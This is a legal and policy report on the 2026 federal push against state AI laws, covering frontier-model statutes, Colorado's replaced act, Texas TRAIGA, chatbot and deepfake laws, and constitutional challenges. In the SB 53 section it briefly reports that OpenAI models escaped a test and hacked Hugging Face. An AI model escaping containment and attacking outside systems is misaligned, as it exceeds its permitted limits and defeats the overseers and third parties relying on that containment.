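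In April an FTC spokesman told Axios that the statement would come out "very soon". The commission voted 2–0 to publish a proposed version and issued it on July 1, nearly four months late. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a company deceives its customers if it secretly steers an AI system towards a goal, such as an ideological one, that users neither ask for nor reasonably expect. This was a change of direction for the commission, whose earlier AI work had largely concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

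The proposal is the closest the order has come to producing an official finding against a particular state law. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's AI Act "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological objectives. It described such a law as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had replaced the act before the announcement.

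The public had until July 31 to comment. The official record of the notice, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), showed 40 comments by July 20. No final version is known, so the FTC has done only part of what section 7 requires.

### The legislative recommendation and its exceptions

Section 8 directed the special adviser for AI and crypto and the president's assistant for science and technology to draft a recommendation for Congress proposing a uniform federal framework that preempts state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy. It set no deadline, and the White House published the recommendation in March 2026. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

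The order's only exceptions for state laws are in this section. Under section 8(b), the recommendation may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on these subjects:

- child safety protections
- computing and data center infrastructure, "other than generally applicable permitting reforms"
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI
- "other topics as shall be determined"

Each exception is narrower or vaguer than it first appears. Under the data center exception, the advisers could not propose overriding a state's AI data center rules as such, but they could propose general permitting changes that happened to override some of them. The procurement exception protects only a state's rules for the AI that its own agencies buy and use, not its rules for private companies. The last item does not specify who will choose the other topics, or when. The exceptions also cover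 only "otherwise lawful" state laws, so a child safety law that violated the First Amendment, for instance, would fall outside them.

The exceptions in Section 8(b) do not limit lawsuits, because they apply only to "the legislative recommendation." The sections on the task force, the Commerce list, federal grants and the FTC contain no similar exceptions, and the attorney general's memorandum does not add any. The Commerce Department could therefore have put a state's child safety rules on its list of onerous laws. Congress can also ignore the exceptions, since a president cannot restrict what it enacts.

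They may still help a state indirectly. If the department challenged a child safety law as an obstacle to national AI policy, the state's lawyers could point out that the president had told his advisers to leave such laws alone. That would not decide the case, but it would weaken the government's argument that the country needs a single rule on the subject.

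## The state laws exposed to a federal challenge

The December order's complaints could apply to many state laws besides Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Commentators have mostly focused on California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers. Other state laws cover chatbots, fake images, training data, and automated decisions about jobs and loans.

### Frontier developer laws in California, New York and Illinois

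California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and relies mainly on disclosure. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down promptly, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

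Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Frontier developers with less revenue need to publish only a more basic report. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standard and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage these risks. A company with a weak framework could therefore comply as long as it published and followed it.

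California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, as *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

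New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, shortly after Trump signed his order that month, but had already agreed with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act much closer to California's.

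New York's RAISE Act still differs in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. The department can also write further rules, so the act could become more demanding without another vote in the legislature.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes further than both by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the requirements for audits and published frameworks start a year later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), this gives developers time to work out how to combine their compliance programs for the three states.

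| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required from 2028 |
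| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

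These penalties are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although repeated violations could add up. None of the three laws requires a developer to get a state's approval before releasing a model, so Trump's warning about fifty separate approvals does not describe them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because the laws are similar and developers operate their models across the country. A company would still face different deadlines and agencies, and any new rules from New York.

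Support for this kind of law extends beyond people who want strict regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a research institute that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stronger measures.

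California may soon attempt those stronger measures. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations for minimum safety standards set by the state and mandatory independent testing. They would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors without human input. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), contrasts this plan with Washington's reliance on voluntary commitments.

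Legislators have not enacted these proposals. If they did, the Justice Department would have a stronger reason to sue than SB 53 gives it, because a California order to shut down a model could cut off users in every other state. Newsom has also signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but as Moses points out, neither requires a developer to hire one.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

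All three laws apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need more than three years to reach that total. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

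A threshold based on computing power is practical because developers can estimate how much they will use before training starts, when nobody can be sure how capable or dangerous the model will be. More computing power has also tended to produce more capable models, but the relationship is loose and changes as companies learn to train models more efficiently.

Soon after California passed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, pointed out that the law's threshold would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. The institute also warned that more efficient training could put more capable and riskier models below the threshold.

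In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws. Some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and many had used considerably fewer operations. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), so it is broadly comparable to the number the state laws use.

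In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably was too. If he is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under all three laws, because a company qualifies once it has trained one model above the threshold. But its duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents apply only to its frontier models, so they would not cover a Claude model below the threshold, however capable it was.

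A company with no model above the threshold would have no obligations under any of the three laws, even if it had billions of dollars in revenue and its models matched those of its regulated competitors.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislators first passed also covered some smaller models that a developer had trained on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called distillation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. That definition has no clause on distillation.

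Kaplan's disclosure weakens the claim that these laws heavily burden AI development, since they may not cover many of the models people use most. It also gives states a reason to lower or replace the threshold, which would bring in more companies and could provoke more federal opposition. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them.

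### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on "high-risk" AI systems. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law, SB 26-189.

The 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or played a substantial part in, important decisions about people, such as those on hiring, lending or housing. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment, so a company could have been responsible for unequal results that nobody intended. The act exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.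 Businesses that used high-risk systems would also have needed a risk management program and regular impact assessments of each system.

The act did not require developers to falsify accurate results, despite the December order's complaint. A company could have responded to unequal results by improving its data or not using the system for that decision. But the federal concern had some basis, because a company worried about liability might have found it cheaper to adjust the model's output until the differences disappeared.

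Colorado senators introduced the replacement on May 1 and gave it final approval by 34 votes to 1 on May 12, after the House had passed it by 57 to 6. It will apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes a law mostly about informing people and letting them challenge a decision.

The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. Developers must provide documentation of each system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations to the businesses that use it. Those businesses must tell people when they are dealing with such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language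 what part the system played. The person can then request a meaningful human review and ask to correct factual errors in their data.

The state attorney general will enforce the law and, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. The law does not create a new right for individuals to sue, but it specifies how courts should divide the blame between developers and users of AI when someone sues under existing discrimination law. Holland & Knight (2026) warned companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers, because the law voids clauses that make one party cover the cost of another's discriminatory acts.

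Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, describes the change as a shift from preventing algorithmic discrimination towards giving notice. That removes most of what the White House objected to in its December order. A company could still face a discrimination claim over an automated decision, as it could before Colorado passed either law. Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit, which began as a challenge to the old act, could still delay the new one.

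### Texas's law on harmful intent

Republican-led Texas addressed some of the same problems in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. An early draft resembled Colorado's act, but legislators removed most of the duties on private companies before passing the bill.

TRAIGA prohibits developing or deploying AI systems for certain harmful purposes, including encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes, producing child sexual abuse material, and unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. The prohibitions depend on intent, and under the act a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove an intent to discriminate. A Texas employer whose hiring software rejected more women than men would therefore break this law only if someone had intended that result. Colorado's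 2024 act could have applied to the same employer.

The act also requires the state's own agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and bars the agencies from using AI to give people social scores. Companies can apply to test AI products for up to three years in a program that relaxes some state rules.

Only the Texas attorney general, who must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation, can enforce TRAIGA. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be corrected, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot. A federal challenge looks unlikely because the law lacks the feature of Colorado's act that the administration most disliked, and because Texas supports Trump.

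### Chatbots, fake images and training data

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or another personal relationship. An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. It must also have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to direct users at risk to crisis services. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000, which gives companies more reason to comply than if only an attorney general could enforce the law.

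Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools is a deepfake law, which covers realistic fake images, video or audio. Many such laws punish the person who makes or shares a fake. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025, for instance, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Minnesota's ban instead targets the tools that produce the images, so it can directly affect AI companies such as xAI.

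California's AB 2013 also requires developers of generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, to post documentation about their training data. The law covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the text of SB 53. Developers must disclose, for example, whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. AB 2013 has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it applies to many companies that SB 53 does not cover. xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, partly to protect its trade secrets.

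### Which laws federal officials have named

Federal officials have singled out far fewer state laws than commentators have. The table separates criticism of a particular law from general complaints about a state.

| Law | Federal position | Expectations of commentators |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | **Named** in the December order and the FTC's July proposal; the Justice Department intervened against it | Widely expected as a target before the state replaced it |
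| Minnesota's "nudify" ban | **Named** in a Justice Department filing in August 2026 | Not among the early predictions |
| California SB 53 | Trump complained about the state, not this law | Axios saw it as a likely early target |
| New York RAISE Act | Trump complained about the state, not this law | Axios saw it as a likely early target |
| Illinois SB 315 | Trump complained about the state before it passed this law | Exposed because it resembles the other two and adds audits |
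| Colorado SB 26-189 | No criticism known | Possible delay from xAI's case |
| California AB 2013 | No criticism known | Exposed because the order objects to some forced disclosures |
| California SB 243 | No criticism known; Sacks promised to leave child safety laws alone | Less exposed while that promise holds |
| Texas TRAIGA | No criticism known | Rarely mentioned |

The predictions about California and New York are reasonable but have not yet come true. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* said only that federal opposition was possible. In November 2026, Moses listed California's laws among the task force's targets, but no federal lawsuit against SB 53 has come to light. xAI had already challenged both of the laws that the Justice Department has opposed in court, so a company's decision to sue may predict federal action better than a law's size or fame.

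### How many state AI laws there are

Counts of state AI laws vary widely, even for the same year. MultiState counted 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, of which 145 became law. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states had enacted or adopted about 100 measures by the middle of that year. The Future of Privacy Forum tracked only 210 bills in 42 states, about 20 of which passed. The Brennan Center counted more than 149 significant laws over several years.

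Counts of state AI legislation differ mostly because trackers include different things. A broad tracker may include any bill that mentions AI, such as one that funds a university program, sets up a study committee or requires schools to write a policy. The Future of Privacy Forum focused on bills that would directly affect how private companies develop or use AI. Some trackers also include resolutions, which usually have no legal force, or keep separate lists for subjects such as facial recognition. Identical bills in a state's two chambers can count once or twice. Counts also depend on the date, because governors sign many bills after the legislature adjourns.

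Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026, so that year's totals are likely to be higher. Sacks's figure of about 1,000 bills was roughly in line with the broader trackers. But bill counts are a poor measure of the burden on AI companies, because most bills failed and many that passed apply to government agencies, schools or people who misuse AI. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws enacted in California in 2025. Of these, only SB 53 was written for frontier developers.

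## The constitutional arguments against state AI laws

Opponents of a state AI law have four main arguments for asking a federal court to strike it down: the law may burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal law, violate freedom of speech, or push companies into treating people differently because of their race or sex. The December order puts commerce first. But when the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI Act in court in April 2026, its complaint relied only on the last of these, equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's client note *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

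### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long read that power as also limiting what states can do when Congress has not acted, as Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, explains.

The core of the doctrine is a ban on protectionism. Courts nearly always strike down a state law that favours local businesses over competitors from elsewhere. An AI law would fail if, for example, it put heavy duties on developers from other states and exempted local ones. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* found that none of the significant state AI laws treats in-state and out-of-state interests differently. Jed Stiglitz, who directs a centre on law and AI at Cornell University, told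 Axios that the argument the administration seemed to have in mind "requires discrimination by one state against other states".

A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail the balancing test of *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, an even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Judges also consider whether the state could have achieved its aim with less effect on other states. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, mainly to improve the reputation of the state's growers. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, which already packed them 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant.

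Because the main AI laws do not discriminate, most of the commerce argument depends on *Pike*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, has done much to promote that argument. Its online post *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* called the doctrine "far from dormant". According to Bullock, the firm argued that bills such as New York's RAISE Act were unlikely to improve safety much, so there would be little benefit to weigh against the burden. Bullock answered that this was a policy judgment, which courts usually leave to legislatures. He also pointed out that the Court in *Pike* had distinguished the cantaloupe rule from safety legislation.

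Courts can still strike down safety laws. *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a series of posts by law professor Bernard Bell for the Yale Journal on Regulation, discusses cases about states that subject the same business to conflicting rules. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona limit on the length of trains, which the state had defended as a safety measure. Railways had to break up long trains at the border or run short ones in neighbouring states too. In 1959 the Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, while Arkansas required straight ones.

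Bell thought that the internet was a natural subject for this kind of claim, and the administration's complaint about a "patchwork" of fifty regimes closely resembles the railways' complaint. But existing state AI laws differ without contradicting each other. A developer that faces different deadlines for reporting an incident can comply with all of them by meeting the shortest. The federal argument would be much stronger if one state required something that another prohibited.

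### How the pork case narrowed the argument

The main obstacle to Trump's complaint that some states regulate beyond their borders is the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever the farm was. Californians bought about 13 percent of the country's pork but produced very little of it. Producers could not easily track which pigs would end up in California, so the rule could end up governing farms across the country.

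The producers conceded that the law put the same burdens on farmers inside and outside California, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*. They argued instead for an "almost per se" rule against any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023). In a national market, almost any product rule in a large state affects businesses elsewhere, so the producers' rule would have threatened many ordinary laws.

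The decision left room for some extraterritoriality claims, because the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. A state might therefore still lose if it tried to control an AI model that nobody there built, sold or used.

The justices were far more divided on the producers' other claim, that the law failed the *Pike* test. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan thought they could, but that the producers had not alleged a substantial enough burden. The other four justices thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden and would have let the claim continue. Barrett agreed with them about the burden, making five justices who held that view. California won, but six justices accepted that courts can balance the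 burdens and benefits of a law that does not discriminate.

This leaves the Justice Department with a possible claim, but it would need good evidence of the burden. The Court also told judges to use "extreme caution" before striking down even-handed laws on this ground. Justice Kavanaugh suggested that challengers might try other parts of the Constitution, including the clause that requires states to respect each other's laws, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant*. No other justice joined his opinion.

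States can also point to changes in technology. In the 1990s a federal court struck down a New York law on online indecency because website owners could not tell which users were in New York, and would therefore have had to follow the law everywhere. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reasoning is out of date because companies can now locate their users and change a service state by state. It cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites and stressed how much the internet had changed.

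The essay is persuasive about chatbots and hiring software, which a company can modify or switch off for users in one state. It is less persuasive about rules on how developers train a model, because a company cannot afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. *Paxton* also helps the states only by analogy, because it was a free speech case.

Some supporters of federal control want courts to go further than existing doctrine. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) argues that a principle has "operated without a name" in more than a century of Supreme Court decisions. He proposes that a state law offends the "spirit" of the Constitution when it obstructs matters too important for individual states to decide. A judge drawn to this argument would have to reconcile it with *Ross*, where the Court declined to create a broad new rule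 against state laws with national effects. a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a discussion with three appellate lawyers, is more cautious and accepts that the clause does not rule out all state AI regulation.

The commerce argument looks weak against the best-known AI laws, mainly because states can cite safety or consumer protection and the administration has not documented a burden large enough to outweigh those interests. The evidence could change if states adopt stricter rules, such as California's proposed power to shut down a model.

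### The search for a federal law that preempts

With no federal AI statute to rely on, the administration's main candidates for preemption are old statutes that Congress wrote without AI in mind.

One proposed basis for preempting state AI laws is the Communications Act of 1934, which gives the Federal Communications Commission its authority. The Act covers telecommunications services, and Bullock objects that AI is not one. He quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who called the attempt to use this statute "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Spiwak's criticism is stronger evidence than an opponent's would be, because he strongly supports preempting state AI laws.

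Another argument for preemption relies on the Federal Trade Commission Act. It holds that a state forces a company to deceive its customers by making it alter a model's truthful answers. Under the commission's precedents, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Bullock points out that a company could avoid misleading anyone by explaining how it had adjusted the model. He also knew of no case in which the commission had used the Act's ban on deceptive practices to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

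Both theories also run into the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read vague statutory language as granting a power of great economic or political significance. In the third part of the Yale Journal on Regulation series, Bell argued that preempting state AI laws would raise a major question, particularly since Congress had just considered and rejected a moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

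Two other statutes might matter for particular laws. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides, and it overrides inconsistent state law. It could help a company that hosts users' AI-generated images, but it is much less likely to help one whose own model writes harmful text, because that company arguably helped create the text. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans job discrimination and overrides any state law that requires or permits an unlawful employment practice. A lawyer could use it against a state rule that forced employers to hire by race. But Title VII itself forbids many practices with unequal effects, so a state rule against such effects does not conflict with it on its face.

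There is no federal disclosure rule for frontier models that state laws could conflict with. The Biden administration tried to require reports from frontier developers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government gather information from industry, but never completed the rule. Even a completed rule would not automatically have displaced state reporting laws, since a company can usually comply with both by filing two reports.

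An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that threats to national security, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, put frontier models "exclusively in the authority of the national government". The closest precedents are about foreign affairs. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the president had made with other governments. Outside foreign affairs, states can usually regulate subjects of national importance, and they have long had their own rules on dangerous chemicals and public health.

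### Compelled facts, compelled opinions and limits on output

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being censored. A law that makes an AI developer publish information therefore regulates its speech, and whether the law survives a challenge often depends on how strictly a judge examines it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards of review.

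| Standard | Where courts use it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* test | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | The law may survive |
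| *Zauderer* test | Required disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

The lenient *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisement. Courts later applied it to cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat. If judges also applied it to disclosures about AI models, most transparency laws would be safe.

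That has become less certain since 2018, when the Supreme Court blocked a California law requiring pregnancy centres to give notices about services, including abortion, which it said was anything but an "uncontroversial" topic. Challengers now argue that many kinds of required statements are controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Yet in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's warning about carrying mobile phones close to the body, even though the court acknowledged a scientific dispute.

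The Ninth Circuit has been more suspicious of laws that require a company to express a judgment. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, racism and misinformation. It suggested the state could have asked for the companies' existing moderation policies, but could not make them address such contested categories. It also blocked a requirement that online services assess how their products might expose children to harmful content, because the law made businesses "opine on" that risk.

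A law requiring developers to disclose where they got their training data is easier to defend than one requiring them to disclose whether the data is biased. A federal judge drew a similar distinction in March 2026, when he refused xAI's request to block California's training data law, AB 2013. He noted that the law did not require disclosures about bias, and thought the disclosures it did require were probably commercial speech because they could help customers compare models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*, and warned that xAI might still win its free speech claim.

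The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. California argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state on this claim. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it says governments should have "substantial leeway" to require the disclosure of accurate facts about products. Its support for a law that compels speech suggests that the dispute is not simply between regulation and the First Amendment.

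xAI has a separate claim that forced disclosure takes its trade secrets without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought the complaint worth following because its arguments could reappear in challenges to other transparency laws.

Courts have not settled whether a state that limits what a model may produce is restricting anyone's protected speech. A developer can argue that the output reflects its choices in training the model, or that users have a right to receive it. A state can answer that nobody chose the particular words or image. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

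Even if AI output is speech, a state may restrict some of it, such as child sexual abuse material and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools is a harder case because it covers any realistic intimate image the tool adds to a picture of a person, which xAI argues is too broad. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused on September 4, 2026, to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, and did not discuss whether the company's First Amendment claim was likely to succeed.

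The administration has strong legal support for its claim that a state cannot dictate which opinions a model expresses. A court would almost certainly strike down a law requiring chatbots to give the state's view on immigration. But such laws are hard to find. Colorado's 2024 act, the example in the December order, did not prescribe any answer. The most useful First Amendment argument for challengers now is therefore the one against compelled judgments, which is more likely to invalidate parts of transparency laws than whole statutes.

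### Equal protection and unequal outcomes

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Courts apply strict scrutiny when a state classifies people by race, and a somewhat less demanding test when it classifies them by sex. The Justice Department had to argue that Colorado's 2024 act made companies classify people by race or sex in practice, because the act did not explicitly order them to.

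Because the act covered unintended differences in results, the department claimed that "statistics alone" could make a company liable. It argued that a company would protect itself by checking its results by race and sex, then adjusting the system until the gap was small enough. Some applicants would then receive a different score because of their race or sex. In the department's view, the state would have compelled that discrimination, even though a private company carried it out. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* quotes the complaint as saying that the act would "distort" model outputs in this way.

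A 2009 Supreme Court decision gives the argument some support. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The Court held that this was itself discrimination under Title VII, unless the city had strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would eventually have to decide whether laws against unequal effects were consistent with equal protection. It has not done so, although its 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions tightened the limits on the use of race generally.

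States can reply that federal law has recognised liability for unequal effects for decades. The Supreme Court first did so for employment in 1971, and in 2015 it did so for housing, while warning that such liability must not lead to quotas. Companies can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race, for example by removing an input that does not predict job performance or by choosing an equally accurate model with less unequal results. The Colorado act also covered only "unlawful" differences, so a company could argue that it did not have to eliminate every statistical gap.

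A ruling that accepted the department's argument in full would also threaten the federal rules against unintentional disparities, which gives a lower court a good reason to be cautious. The administration may not mind, since Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to stop prioritising enforcement of those rules.

The Justice Department also attacked the act's diversity exemption, saying that the state was excusing some forms of discrimination while punishing others. This claim is more direct because it concerns the statute's wording rather than a prediction about how companies would behave. A court could accept it and remove only the exemption, leaving the duty of care in place.

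Colorado's replacement law drops that duty and the exemption, so the equal protection argument can now be made against fewer laws. One of them is an Illinois law that, since January 2026, has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, whether or not the employers intend it. Frontier safety laws and chatbot laws contain no comparable duty.

### What allows the United States to sue a state

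Besides a good argument, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a real injury that a court can remedy, and a cause of action, which is legal permission to ask for that remedy. Whether the Justice Department meets these two requirements depends on which legal argument it chooses.

The Justice Department can most easily establish its right to sue when it argues preemption. A state law that interferes with a federal statute undermines the federal government's authority, and courts have long used their general power to issue injunctions in such cases. The Supreme Court did not question the department's right to sue on this basis in the 2012 Arizona registration case.

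The department can support its commerce argument with *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the federal government obtain an injunction against a railway strike because the government was responsible for interstate commerce and the mail. But in that case the government was removing a physical obstruction to trains, and federal statutes already covered both commerce and the mail. The plaintiffs in dormant Commerce Clause cases are normally businesses that have lost money. Bell could recall no Supreme Court case in which the executive branch had brought such a claim, though he had not searched systematically.

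Bell argued that judges should refuse to hear such claims from the executive branch when the state law does not discriminate. He would rely on the political question doctrine, which keeps courts out of matters that belong to the elected branches. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce. If the president could ask a court to weigh a state law's burdens and benefits, he could obtain a national policy that Congress had never passed, and Congress would then have to act to restore the state law.

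His concern about Congress is reasonable, but his remedy is unusual, as he admitted. The political question doctrine normally bars a claim no matter who brings it, but he would still let companies bring this one. A judge might find it easier to hear the department's case and reject it under *Ross*.

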